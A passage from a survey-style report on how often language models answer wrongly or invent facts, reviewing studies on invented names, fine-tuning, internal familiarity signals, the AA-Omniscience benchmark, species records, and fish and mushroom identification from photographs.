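Jung and Gonen compared the invented names with rare real ones, which appear at most 15 times in Dolma, and common ones, which appear at least 500 times. They calculated the abstention rate for 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of name. Rates for invented names correlated at 0.78 with rates for rare names, but only at 0.31 with rates for common names. When models abstained on invented and rare names, they usually used the same mix of admitting ignorance, asking for context and suggesting alternatives. With common names, they more often accepted that the thing existed and said the question didn't apply to it.

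The correlation concerns how readily a model answers, not how accurately. A model's description of a rare but real festival may be correct, and the comparison didn't measure accuracy. It is therefore reasonable to use invented names to estimate how readily a model answers questions about obscure subjects, but Gemini 3.6 Flash's 42% is not an estimate of its error rate on rare diseases.

Replies that abstain can also contain false claims. Jung and Gonen inspected 64 abstentions by hand and found that 23 went on to make specific claims about related things. Eleven of the 64, or 17%, contained something false. In one example, Mistral 7B was asked about an invented "Delta Air train crash". It replied that this was not a widely known incident, then described a 2017 collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport. A reader could easily take the admission of doubt as a sign that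 the rest of the reply is reliable.

Most of the 23 models are small and open, and several date from 2023 or 2024. The study doesn't include the strongest models available in late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. None of the models could search the web. Jung and Gonen noticed that chatbot apps with search often decline to answer questions about the invented names, probably because the search finds nothing. They expect search to help less in languages with less text online and with rare real terms, for which it returns a few pages that the model may misread.

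### Invented bacteria

At the Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research in Germany, Münch, Safaei and colleagues, in *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, tested 57 models on 200 invented bacteria. The names come in four sets of 50, which range from obvious fakes to names that could fool a microbiologist:

| How they made the name | Example |
|---|---|
| Two English words | Blue Apple |
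| Two Latin words | Corpus magnum |
| Real genus, invented species | Escherichia phantasmus |
| Invented genus, real species name | Pseudobacterium coli |

The models rated their own knowledge of each bacterium as limited, moderate or extensive, rather than describing it. Two of the three versions of the question also let them answer that they had no information. The best models claimed moderate or extensive knowledge in at most 0.5% of replies, and the weakest in about 65%. If "limited" also counts as a false claim, the range is 0.5% to 92%, but that seems too harsh because "limited" was the most modest answer available in one version.

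The best models did much better than Gemini 3.6 Flash did in PhantomBench, but the two tests measure different things. Asking a model to rate its knowledge of a bacterium is more like asking "Does it exist?" than "What does it mean?", and models do well when asked directly whether something exists. A model that rates its knowledge of *Escherichia phantasmus* as nonexistent might still describe its cell wall if asked. The write-up is also undated, so its "frontier" models may not be current.

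### Teaching a model new names

Companies often try to fill gaps in a model's knowledge by *fine-tuning* it, or training it further on their own documents. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, Porwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 1,260 questions and answers about a software library that was probably not in its original training data. The fine-tuned model answered about 80% of the test questions correctly, but the test questions closely resembled the training questions.

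The experiment used 39 function names to test what the chatbot had actually learned. For 23 of them, such as "add_data", a reader could guess the function's purpose from its name. The other 16, such as "improve", were less clear. A function had to pass each test to go on to the next.

| Test | Guessable names | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 23 | 16 |
| Described the function correctly | 20 | 3 |
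| Named the function, given a task | 9 | 0 |
| Picked it out from similar names | 1 | 0 |

The drop from 9 to 1 suggests that the model was mostly guessing with the guessable names too. When several names fitted the task, it could no longer pick out the real one. Earlier work also found this failure to get from a task to a name. According to the literature review in *The Future of Facts* (2026), a model fine-tuned on "A is B" doesn't thereby learn that "B is A". Porwal and colleagues acknowledge that their model and dataset were small. Llama 2 is from 2023, and they adjusted only about 1% of its parameters, so a current model with more thorough training might well do better.

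Fine-tuning can also make a model less accurate about facts it learned earlier. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), researchers trained a model on 10,000 facts about invented places. Some of the places had names made from fragments of real place names, while others had names in which random characters replaced some of those fragments. The model lost more of its earlier knowledge when the invented names were more similar to real ones. This may be a particular problem in natural history, where hundreds of species can share a genus name, so their full names differ by only one word.

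### Signals of familiarity inside a model

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got everything wrong. A language model turns each word of a question into a long list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. The researchers analysed these numbers with a *sparse autoencoder*, a program that breaks them down into many separate signals, only a few of which are active at once.

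Across all four subjects, one signal was active mainly on known names and another mainly on unknown ones. "Michael Jordan" activated the known signal, while the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the unknown one. When the researchers artificially strengthened the unknown signal, the 2B model declined nearly every question, even one about a famous player. When they strengthened the known signal, the model invented facts about "Wilson Brown", a nonexistent player it had previously declined to describe. The known signal also increased the attention that later parts of the model gave to the name as they retrieved facts.

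A model may hallucinate about a half-familiar name because it has seen the name often enough to activate the "known" signal without having learned the fact the user wants. The signal then suppresses "I don't know", and the model supplies something plausible. Anthropic's 2025 work tracing the steps inside a Claude model supports this account. According to the summary in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026), the work identified "known answer" signals that cause hallucinations when they misfire.

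Brzezinka's own experiments show that a model can recognise a name and still get facts about the person wrong. They cover four Polish models, called Bielik, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. Measurements of internal activity separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, even in the smallest model, and from obscure real ones just as well. But when Brzezinka asked about 42 famous athletes five times each, the smallest model described none of them correctly all five times, and the largest did so for only 19. More lenient marking, which forgave omissions and answers cut short, raised these numbers to 6 and 33. The small models often identified an athlete correctly and then added invented honours, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski.

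The Bielik models also made almost no use of the distinction between familiar and unfamiliar names. In 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes, they refused twice and hedged once. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that Gemma 2 2B can contain the information that a name is unfamiliar without that information affecting what it writes. A simple classifier that read the model's internal numbers could tell questions about invented things from questions about real ones without error, yet the model made up answers to roughly 70% of the questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia". Strengthening the internal pattern that best separated real from invented names made the model refuse less often, and the pattern that did produce refusals was almost unrelated to it.

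Che and Li raise a more serious doubt about Ferrando and colleagues' account. They confirmed that greatly strengthening the unknown signal makes Gemma 2 2B abstain on 79% of questions, up from 33%, but this pushes the signal far beyond any level it reaches in normal use. When they set it near the top of its natural range, abstention changed by 1.5 percentage points, within the margin of error. They also copied the signals between matched questions about known and unknown names, which reproduced at most 12% of the normal difference in abstention. The two signals do track familiarity, but they probably don't explain much of the model's decision to answer.

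A broader measure of familiarity had a larger effect in Llama 3.1 8B. Copying it from questions about unknown names to questions about known ones reproduced 89% of the difference in abstention. Removing it eliminated only 7% of that difference, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information. It's still plausible that familiarity affects whether a model abstains, but researchers haven't established how. Most of this evidence also comes from small models.

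Knowledge of a particular subject can be concentrated in a small part of a model. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) identifies single units in Qwen2.5-7B that are each tied to one person or thing. Suppressing one of these units erased the model's recall of that subject but not its recall of others. The same unit responded to aliases, acronyms and misspellings. The evidence was less clear in other model families.

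Developers could read the familiarity signal directly and make the chatbot abstain whenever the signal is weak, but *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) warns that such a rule abstains more often on rare but real subjects. The rule would stop a chatbot from describing *Escherichia phantasmus*, but it would also withhold correct answers about real bacteria that few people have written about. It would not prevent the error about Lewandowski's invented championship, because his name is very familiar.

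## Question sets that compare many fields

Questions about invented names measure how readily a model guesses, but not how much it knows. Measuring both requires many questions with real answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has a test called AA-Omniscience that covers several specialist fields and has results for models released as recently as November 2026.

### How AA-Omniscience works

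The original version, from November 2025, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; law; health; software engineering; humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. Natural history has no domain of its own. Jackson and colleagues chose fields that account for a large share of US wages and where people increasingly use chatbots.

A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documentation and well-known publications, then revised or discarded the bad ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many right answers, so the program revised it to specify a Privy Council case from 2020. It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because the answer is a fact about a web page rather than about Python.

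The researchers also tested the questions on models from many labs and used the results to keep the set difficult. A model that gets 39% right on AA-Omniscience would therefore do much better on the questions people usually ask.

The models can't search, and they are instructed to give only the answer and to admit ignorance rather than get it wrong. Few users tell a model to admit ignorance, so models may well guess more in ordinary use. The format also leaves little room for the hedged answers that Yona and colleagues recommend.

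Another model grades the replies and requires precise answers. If the right answer is version 1.5.0 of a program, it marks "1.5" wrong. Grading is more lenient when a reply begins by disclaiming knowledge. In one grading example, the question is who proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy, and the correct answer is Carl Ginet. A reply that disclaims knowledge but then names Alvin Goldman and Ginet as possibilities counts as not attempted.

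### Knowing more and guessing less

At launch, only three of the 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones: Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%. On the questions it didn't get right, GPT-5 gave a wrong answer 81% of the time instead of declining, compared with 64% for Grok 4. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a much cheaper model, got only 16% right but ranked above GPT-5 because it declined to answer most of the questions it didn't get right.

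The table follows the original questions through the next ten months. "About" marks figures calculated from the other two columns.

| Model | Date of result | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | November 2025 | 16% | 26% | about −6 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 48% | 5 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | November 2025 | 39% | 81% | about −10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Late 2025 | 56% | 88% | 16 |
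| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Early 2026 | 55% | 50% | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 57% | about 86% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | About September 2026 | 67% | about 73% | 43 |

Google's two models are the clearest evidence that how much a model knows and how often it guesses are separate traits. Gemini 3.1 Pro got slightly fewer questions right than Gemini 3 Pro, yet Artificial Analysis gave it twice the score. The whole gain came from guessing less, which cut its hallucination rate by 38 percentage points, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of spring 2026, but Jackson and colleagues ranked it behind both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 because it guessed so often.

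A model that knows very little can also have a low hallucination rate if it rarely guesses. MiniCPM5-1B, which is tiny by current standards, had the lowest rate on the original questions, at 1%.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with a version of 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company dropped questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had made public, added new questions, and corrected faulty ones. Most models score lower on the new version, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable.

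Claude Fable 5.2 leads the new version, with 79% accuracy and a score of 67. Artificial Analysis' figures imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. That is roughly 57% of the questions it did not answer correctly, a share known as the hallucination rate. GPT-6.2 Astra is second in accuracy, and its hallucination rate at maximum effort is 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Gemini 4 Argon's rate is 4%.

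These high rates now correspond to a smaller share of wrong answers than they used to. In 2025, GPT-5's rate of 81% meant it answered about half the questions wrong, while Fable 5.2's rate of 57% means it answers about an eighth of a harder set wrong.

How long a model reasons may also affect its rate. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4% at medium effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), put it at 11% at the model's launch in October, when Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported results at high effort. Fable 5.2's rate barely changes between high and maximum effort, so there is no general rule.

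### An odd incentive in the combined score

Artificial Analysis also uses the test in its Intelligence Index, an overall ranking of models. A model can earn up to 10 of the index's 100 points for accuracy, and up to 5 for avoiding wrong answers on the questions it doesn't answer correctly. This scoring gives developers a reason to discourage guessing.

However, combining the two measures in this way can lower a model's score when it learns more, because the hallucination rate can rise as a model improves. Suppose a model gets 2,370 of the 3,000 questions right, gets 360 wrong and declines 270, which is close to Fable 5.2's record. It earns 10.04 of the 15 points. If it learned the answers to 100 of the questions it had declined and made no new mistakes, its total would fall to 9.84, while its index would rise from 67 to about 70.

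### A second general test

HLE-Diamond is a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. It has 1,000 questions, half on knowledge and half on reasoning, and models answer them without tools.

The same models rank highest on HLE-Diamond and AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first on both tests in late October. By mid-November, Claude Fable 5.2 led HLE-Diamond and GPT-6.2 Astra was second, the same order as for accuracy on AA-Omniscience. This is only weak confirmation that the models know more facts, because half of HLE-Diamond tests reasoning.

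HLE-Diamond's score counts only right answers, so someone choosing between Carbon and Astra on that score alone would not see that one guesses far more often than the other.

### Whether one field is worse than another

No model led in every field at launch. Claude 4.1 Opus came first in law, software engineering and the humanities. GPT-5.1 came first in business, and Grok 4 came first in health and science. Grok 4 Fast ranked sixteenth overall but seventh in science. Jackson and colleagues conclude that users should choose a model by its results in their own field.

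The published charts don't show whether chatbots are worse at law or at health. For current models, Artificial Analysis colours each domain separately, with green for the best score in that domain and red for the worst, so a model that is green in law and red in health could still have the higher score in health.

Raw scores for each domain wouldn't show which fields a model is worse at either, because nobody matched the questions for difficulty or rarity. Jackson and colleagues generally removed questions that depend on a particular text, but made an exception for fields like law, where knowing specific sections and provisions is part of the subject. One of their grading examples asks for the county where a 79-acre farm stood in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 Arkansas case. A health question asks how many arteries cross the pelvic brim in adult men, which any detailed anatomy textbook covers.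 A model that answers only the health question correctly isn't necessarily worse at law.

A mismatch like this can produce a large gap by itself. Suppose that in both health and law, a model correctly answers 90% of questions about well-documented facts and 30% of questions about rare ones. If 70% of the health questions concern well-documented facts but only 30% of the law questions do, the model will score 72% in health and 48% in law, a gap of 24 points.

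Filtering out easy questions can hide a real gap between fields. If models are far more accurate on health than on law, the filter will remove more of the health questions. The ones that remain could be about as hard as the law questions, and models would then score about the same in both fields.

Even the finding that different models lead in different fields is less reliable than it looks. The index penalizes wrong answers, so a model that guesses less gains an advantage as questions get harder. In the example below, one model has Grok 4's overall hallucination rate of 64% and the other has Claude 4.1 Opus's 48%. The accuracy figures are invented, and the model that guesses more is always five percentage points more accurate.

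| | Accuracy, easier field | Index, easier field | Accuracy, harder field | Index, harder field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolder model (64%) | 60% | 34.4 | 25% | −23.0 |
| More cautious model (48%) | 55% | 33.4 | 20% | −18.4 |

The model that guesses more often scores higher on the index in the easier field and lower in the harder one, although it answers more questions correctly in both. Claude's lead in law might therefore reflect a greater tendency to abstain rather than more legal knowledge. Accuracy and hallucination rates for each domain would be more informative than the index.

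Comparisons between narrower topics are also noisy. A set of 3,000 questions on 42 topics averages about 71 per topic. If a model gets 60% of a topic's questions right, chance alone gives that score a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Jackson and colleagues advise against drawing conclusions about individual domains from their 600 public questions, which come to about 100 per domain.

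The questions are all in English, and many of the sources are American or British. A good score in law may be a poor measure of how well a model knows French or Brazilian law.

A fair comparison of fields would need questions matched for rarity, perhaps by counting relevant training documents as Kandpal and colleagues did. The questions would also need to be matched for the kind of answer they require, since Jung and Gonen found that models guess more readily at definitions than at dates. Until someone does this, AA-Omniscience is poor evidence about which fields models get wrong, though it is good evidence about which models guess.

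### What short questions leave out

AA-Omniscience only includes questions with one short, unambiguous answer, which leaves out much of what people ask specialists. For example, the right dose of a drug may depend on the patient's age and kidney function, and a bird may nest in different places in different parts of its range. A model could be excellent at recalling names and dates and still explain these things badly.

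Short questions can't detect omissions either. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on SWE-Atlas-QnA, a set of questions about software. Artificial Analysis attributes the drop to replies leaving out key facts more often. Some tests of longer work check for both omissions and inventions. In its version of a legal test from the company Harvey, Artificial Analysis now gives no credit for a document that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

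AA-Omniscience also leaves out retrieval, which many people now use. Its hallucination rates may still matter for chatbots that search, because a model that doesn't recognize a gap in its knowledge may not look up the answer. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models like Claude 4.5 Haiku, which answer few questions correctly but often decline instead of guessing, may be particularly well suited to search tools. That is plausible, but their test doesn't measure whether a model that declines a question without search would answer it correctly with search.

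## Natural history: descriptions checked against species records

AA-Omniscience has no natural history domain, but researchers can check a chatbot's claims about species against the detailed records biologists keep. One of the largest collections is the Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which covered more than 169,000 species by March 2025. It records each species' classification, the countries where it lives, the threats to it and its conservation status, such as Vulnerable or Endangered.

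*Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information* (Uryu, 2025) compared five models' answers with the Red List entries for 21,955 species. The models, tested in August 2025 without web search, were GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Newer models may well score higher.

| Task | How the models answered | Average accuracy | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
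| Classification, from kingdom to family | Multiple choice | 94.9% | GPT-4.1, 98.2% |
| Countries where the species lives | A list, using 195 permitted names | 45.6% | GPT-4.1, 53.4% |
| Threats | A list, using 12 categories | 46.4% | Claude Sonnet 4, 47.5% |
| Conservation status | One of nine categories, or "null" | 27.2% | GPT-4.1, 42.8% |

### Countries and threats

A list of countries can be partly right, so a single accuracy figure doesn't describe it well. Suppose a frog lives in four countries, and a model names five, of which one is correct. Precision, the share of named countries that are correct, is 20%. Recall, the share of the frog's actual countries that the model named, is 25%. Overlap divides the one shared country by the eight on either list, which gives 12.5%.

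In Uryu's test, an average of 23.4% of the countries a model named for a species were correct (precision), and the model named an average of 20.5% of the correct countries (recall).

On average, the models' precision was higher than their recall, so they seem to have named too few countries as well as some wrong ones. Uryu says they named too many, but that would have made precision lower than recall, as it did for the frog.

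Some of the other range figures are inconsistent. The average overlap was 20.4%, the same as the share of lists that were completely right. That could happen only if every other list had no correct countries, and then precision would also be 20.4%. It's also unclear how an overlap of 20.4% becomes an accuracy of 45.6%. The models clearly did badly on ranges, but 45.6% is probably too high.

The threat figures are even harder to reconcile. Uryu reports that 90.3% of replies included at least one correct threat, but that average recall was only 2.9%. There are 12 categories of threat, so a reply with at least one correct threat includes at least a twelfth of the real ones. Average recall therefore can't be below 90.3% ÷ 12, or 7.5%. The same minimum applies to average precision, but Uryu gives it as 4.2%. The study's appendix mentions two ways of scoring threats, one strict and one that matches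 by meaning, so the figures may come from different scoring rules. Until someone recalculates them, they are poor evidence of how well models know the threats to a species.

### Remembering a status and working one out

Uryu concludes that models retrieve knowledge well but reason poorly about ecology, and attributes this to the architecture of language models. But the status question didn't require reasoning, because the models got only a species' name and had to supply the category that IUCN's assessors had chosen. A test of reasoning would give the models population figures and ask them to apply IUCN's thresholds, as the assessors do. For example, assessors can list a species as Endangered if its population has fallen by at least 50% over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer.

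Classification was also easier for two reasons. First, it was the only multiple-choice task, so the models had to recognize the right answer rather than produce it. Accuracy fell from 98.0% to 91.8% when the wrong options were close relatives of the species instead of random groups. Second, models can infer much of a species' classification from its genus. Every species of *Quercus* is an oak and belongs to the beech family, so a model can classify an oak it has never read about. It can't infer the oak's range in the same way, because species in one genus often live in different countries.

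The models' average status score of 27.2% was lower than the 32.2% that a program would have scored by giving every species the most common status, although Uryu says it was higher. Only GPT-4.1 beat the program, and the other four models averaged about 23%. Some of their failures may have been abstentions, since they were instructed to reply "null" if they couldn't determine the status, but Uryu doesn't report how often they did.

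Uryu's main evidence that models can't apply thresholds is that they confuse neighbouring categories, such as Endangered and Vulnerable. On average, their answers were about one step away from the right category. But a model that had only partly learned a species' status, or had learned it from an old assessment, would make the same mistakes. All the assessments in the test date from 2022 or 2023, so for species that changed category, much of the training text would have given the earlier one. Uryu also says that 2,862 cases of confusion between Endangered and Vulnerable make up 21.2% of all errors. However, 27.2% accuracy on 109,755 answers means about 80,000 errors, so these cases make up less than 4% of them.

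GPT-4.1 and the other models broadly share an architecture, so architecture doesn't easily explain the large gap between them. Uryu deliberately left out models that reason before answering, such as OpenAI's o3, so the study didn't test whether reasoning would help.

An earlier study suggests that accuracy depends on the form of the question. *Large language models possess some ecological knowledge, but how much?* (Dorm, Millard and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, on species' ranges, threats and physical traits. The models were about 20 percentage points better than simple baselines at judging whether a species was present in a place, but much weaker at producing a whole range map. Both tasks draw on knowledge of where the species lives, but a map requires the model to supply every location itself. On threats, the models were only about 10 points better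 than random guessing, a result that is easier to interpret than Uryu's.

Models do much better when they can read about the species first. In *Human-in-the-loop large language models can accelerate biodiversity data mobilisation and synthesis*, models extracted data on Philippine land vertebrates from written sources with more than 90% accuracy, although accuracy was very low for some groups. This suggests that the failures in Uryu's test happened mostly because the models couldn't recall the facts.

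### Little-studied groups

The models classified fungi almost as accurately as vertebrates (87.5% and 95.6%). When they named the countries where a species lives, the gap was much larger, with accuracy of 16.7% for fungi and 53.5% for vertebrates. Their accuracy on conservation status also varied by group, from 50.8% for mammals to 33.5% for amphibians and 19.3% for plants.

Models scored higher for amphibians than for mammals on the countries where species live, at 59.2% against 51%. Among vertebrate groups, amphibians also had the highest classification score and birds the lowest. These results do not fully support Uryu's argument that models know most about the animals people like best. Uryu suggests that amphibians' ranges are easier to learn because many species live in a small area. Their names may help too. A frog called *peruvianus* probably lives in Peru, and Mallen and colleagues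 found that models could often answer questions about countries by guessing from a name.

Range size might also explain part of the gap between vertebrates and fungi, because a chatbot has to list many countries for a fungus that grows all over Europe. Uryu reports that the differences between groups persisted after controlling for range size, but doesn't give the adjusted scores for countries. The result for fungi also comes from only 224 species, compared with 10,575 for vertebrates.

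The test probably overstates how much the models know about nature as a whole. Specialists have already assessed every species in it, and nearly half are vertebrates. Only 1,353 are invertebrates, although most animal species are invertebrates and the Red List has not yet assessed the great majority of them. Even within a single group, such as beetles, a chatbot would probably do worse on a species chosen at random than on one chosen from the Red List.

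In *FishNet++*, Khan, Radwan and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to translate between the common and scientific names of 35,133 fish species. It was right 3.6% of the time, compared with 40.0% on a set of birds. The test used no photographs, so errors in image recognition can't explain the difference.

This comparison exaggerates the gap in accuracy between fish and birds. The bird set contains 200 species, mostly from North America, while the fish list includes thousands of species that hardly anyone has written about. If Khan and colleagues had chosen 200 fish that people often eat or keep in aquariums, the model might have done nearly as well as it did on birds. The result is better evidence that models are inaccurate about obscure species than that they are especially inaccurate about fish.

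A chatbot can also neglect most of a group while saying nothing false about its best-known members. In *Some Insects Are More Equal Than Others*, Moser, Krogmann and Wanke (2025) questioned ten popular chatbots about six kinds of insect. According to Naturkundemuseum Stuttgart's *Why does artificial intelligence dislike wasps?*, they asked for words associated with each kind, a rating from −5 to +5, and ten insects that conservationists should consider. The chatbots mostly treated "bees" as honeybees and "wasps" as yellowjackets, and favoured North American species when recommending insects to protect.

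Most of the roughly 20,000 species of bee live alone and make no honey. A chatbot that says bees live in large colonies and store honey is substituting honeybees for bees in general. Checking the description against the Red List wouldn't catch this, because the list has entries for species and not for "bees". Moser and colleagues asked for associations and recommendations, so their study doesn't show how often chatbots make this mistake in full descriptions. The study found that chatbots portrayed wasps, flies and mosquitoes more negatively than bees and butterflies, but that is a bias in emphasis and not necessarily an error.

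### Naming a species from a photograph

People often show a chatbot a photograph because they don't know the name of what they have found. If the chatbot names the wrong species, its whole description may be of that species instead of the one in the photograph.

Khan and colleagues tested this with photographs of more than 17,000 fish species. They separated the species with at least three photographs in their collection from those with only one or two, a rough measure of how often people photograph each species. They also checked whether a wrong answer was at least in the right genus or family.

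| Model | Photographs of the species | Right species | Right genus | Right family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Three or more | 17.9% | 34.2% | 53.6% |
| GPT-4o | One or two | 1.2% | 14.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Three or more | 6.2% | 18.2% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | One or two | 0.2% | 5.1% | 14.3% |

For the rarely photographed fish, GPT-4o got the family right about thirty times as often as the species. Results from the written tests are similar. Models usually identify roughly what kind of organism a name refers to, but they often get its range and status wrong. They do worst on groups that few people study, as the theory described earlier predicts.

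Chatbots have particular trouble with closely related species. Khan and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-VL a fish and asked whether it was a certain species. The model correctly rejected a wrong species 67% of the time when it was chosen at random, but only 35% of the time when it resembled the right one, which is worse than guessing at random. In the test with similar species, the model also accepted the correct name less often, 56% of the time instead of 81%, although that question did not involve the look-alike.

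Fine-tuning on the fish photographs raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 6.2% to 37.0% on the species with three or more photographs. The model kept the same basic architecture, so a lack of suitable training data probably caused much of its low initial accuracy. Giving it written descriptions of ten candidate species raised accuracy to only 7.1%, because the program that selected the candidates was also poor at recognizing fish.

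### Mushrooms and their look-alikes

Newer models are much better at identifying species from photographs, but they are still far from reliable on mushrooms. In September 2026 the company Quesma gave nine models 1,040 photographs of 55 edible and poisonous species found in Poland. The test is the company's own, but Quesma published the code, the list of photographs and every answer. The photographs come from the Atlas of Danish Fungi, where experts verify the identifications, some of them with DNA. Each model had to reply with only the Latin names of the five most likely species.

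| Model | First guess right | Right species among five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65% | 85% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 54% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51% | 70% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 47% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42% | 61% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 35% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 30% | 49% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash beat GPT-6 Astra by 11 points at less than a quarter of the cost, so a model's general ability is a poor guide to how well it identifies mushrooms. The scores may be somewhat inflated because the photographs are public and some models may have trained on them. But even an expert might fail to identify some of these mushrooms from one photograph, and Quesma didn't test any experts for comparison.

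These scores don't show which mistakes are dangerous. In an earlier round with a slightly different set of models, Quesma counted how often the models called each species edible. All five mushrooms in this table can kill someone who eats them.

| Mushroom | Right | Called an edible species | Edible species the models named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death cap | 46% | 17% | Grisette, ochre brittlegill |
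| Funeral bell | 39% | 23% | Sheathed woodtuft, velvet shank |
| Fool's funnel | 30% | 49% | The miller, field mushroom |
| Splendid webcap | 16% | 27% | Chanterelle, American slippery jack |
| Fatal dapperling | 5% | 32% | White dapperling, fairy ring champignon |

The models correctly identified the hornbeam bolete, an edible species, only 9% of the time, less often than the death cap. But 73% of the time they mistook it for another edible species, an error that wouldn't harm anyone who ate it. About half of all answers for the fool's funnel could have led to a poisoning. Some of the models' errors resemble those of human foragers, who also mistake deadly webcaps for chanterelles.

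The most accurate models in that round, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash, called about 12% of the poisonous mushrooms edible. Qwen3.8 27B called more than a third of them edible. Muse Spark 1.2 had a low rate of this error, but mainly because it often declined to guess. Telling the models that the photographs came from Denmark didn't help, although it should have ruled out species that grow only in America.

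Dedicated identification apps aren't a safe alternative. A 2026 study in *npj Science of Food* tested 12 identification tools on more than 100 photographs of nearly 60 mushroom species. The best tool was wrong almost one time in seven and the worst more than nine times in ten, according to the South Gippsland Sentinel-Times' *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification*. One tool identified a mushroom as an apple. The French health agency ANSES advises people not to eat mushrooms they have identified only with an app, according to *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning*.

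Snake identification apps can be just as inaccurate. *Digital Health Apps and Web-Based Platforms to Support the Prevention and Management* of snakebite describes a small trial in which one app correctly identified 2 of 24 photographs and labelled the snake nonvenomous in 10. Another app gave no result for any of the 24, which is safer than giving a wrong one.

### Listing features of the wrong species

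Quesma also asked the models "What mushroom is that?" and let them answer in their own words. It published a few hand-picked answers, which illustrate errors but don't show how common those errors are.

One photograph showed a brown roll-rim, a deadly species. All eight published answers named an edible mushroom as the most likely match. Five chose shiitake, two the scaly sawgill and one the shaggy parasol. Gemini 3.8 Flash said without qualification that it was a shiitake and listed the "key identifying characteristics" supposedly visible in the photograph. Shiitake grows on wood, so the model added that it sometimes fruits from buried wood and appears to grow from the soil. That explanation could have reassured a reader who noticed the soil and began to doubt the answer.

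The models described the same gills differently depending on which mushroom they had named. Two of the answers that named shiitake described the gills as running slightly down the stem. The answer that named the shaggy parasol, whose gills don't touch the stem, described the gills in the photograph as visibly free of it. One model mistook a fool's funnel for a field mushroom, which has pink gills that turn brown, and reported "pink-to-brown gills". Other models described the gills in that photograph as pale cream. The models may have misread the gills first and chosen a species to match, but it seems at least as likely that they chose the species first and then listed that species' known features.

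Khan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL to explain its identifications, using explanations written by another model. They gave that other model the correct name and a description of the species, and asked it to justify the name. After this training, Qwen2.5-VL identified a stoplight parrotfish partly by its type of scale, but also wrote that the scales weren't clearly visible. The explanations don't show how the model reached the name, even though they read as if it had worked through the evidence.

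A wrong name can also make good advice dangerous. The death cap is one of the most poisonous mushrooms in the world, but eight of the nine published answers about one photographed from above suggested that it was a brittlegill. At least two of them suggested tasting a tiny piece and spitting it out, which is standard advice for distinguishing brittlegills.

Most answers included a warning. Quesma showed all nine models 360 photographs of 19 poisonous species, and the shiitake answer was the only dangerous mistake without a warning. Letting the models answer freely didn't make them more accurate. GPT-6 Astra named the right species in 32% of its free answers, compared with 54% when it had to give a list of names. Most other models scored about the same either way.

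A mycologist would ask to see the underside, the base of the stem and the place where the mushroom grew. GPT-6 Astra asked for more evidence every time its guess was wrong, but also 88% of the time when it was right, so its requests are little help in judging whether to trust a guess. Gemini 3.8 Flash asked 32% of the time when it was right and 81% when it was wrong, so its requests are more informative. It was the most accurate model in the test, but it gave nearly a fifth of its wrong identifications without asking for more evidence.

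## Medicine: answers marked by clinicians

No database records everything a doctor should do for a particular patient, so researchers who test chatbots' medical answers depend on clinicians to judge what a good answer should contain and how much harm a bad one could do.

### How clinicians mark an answer

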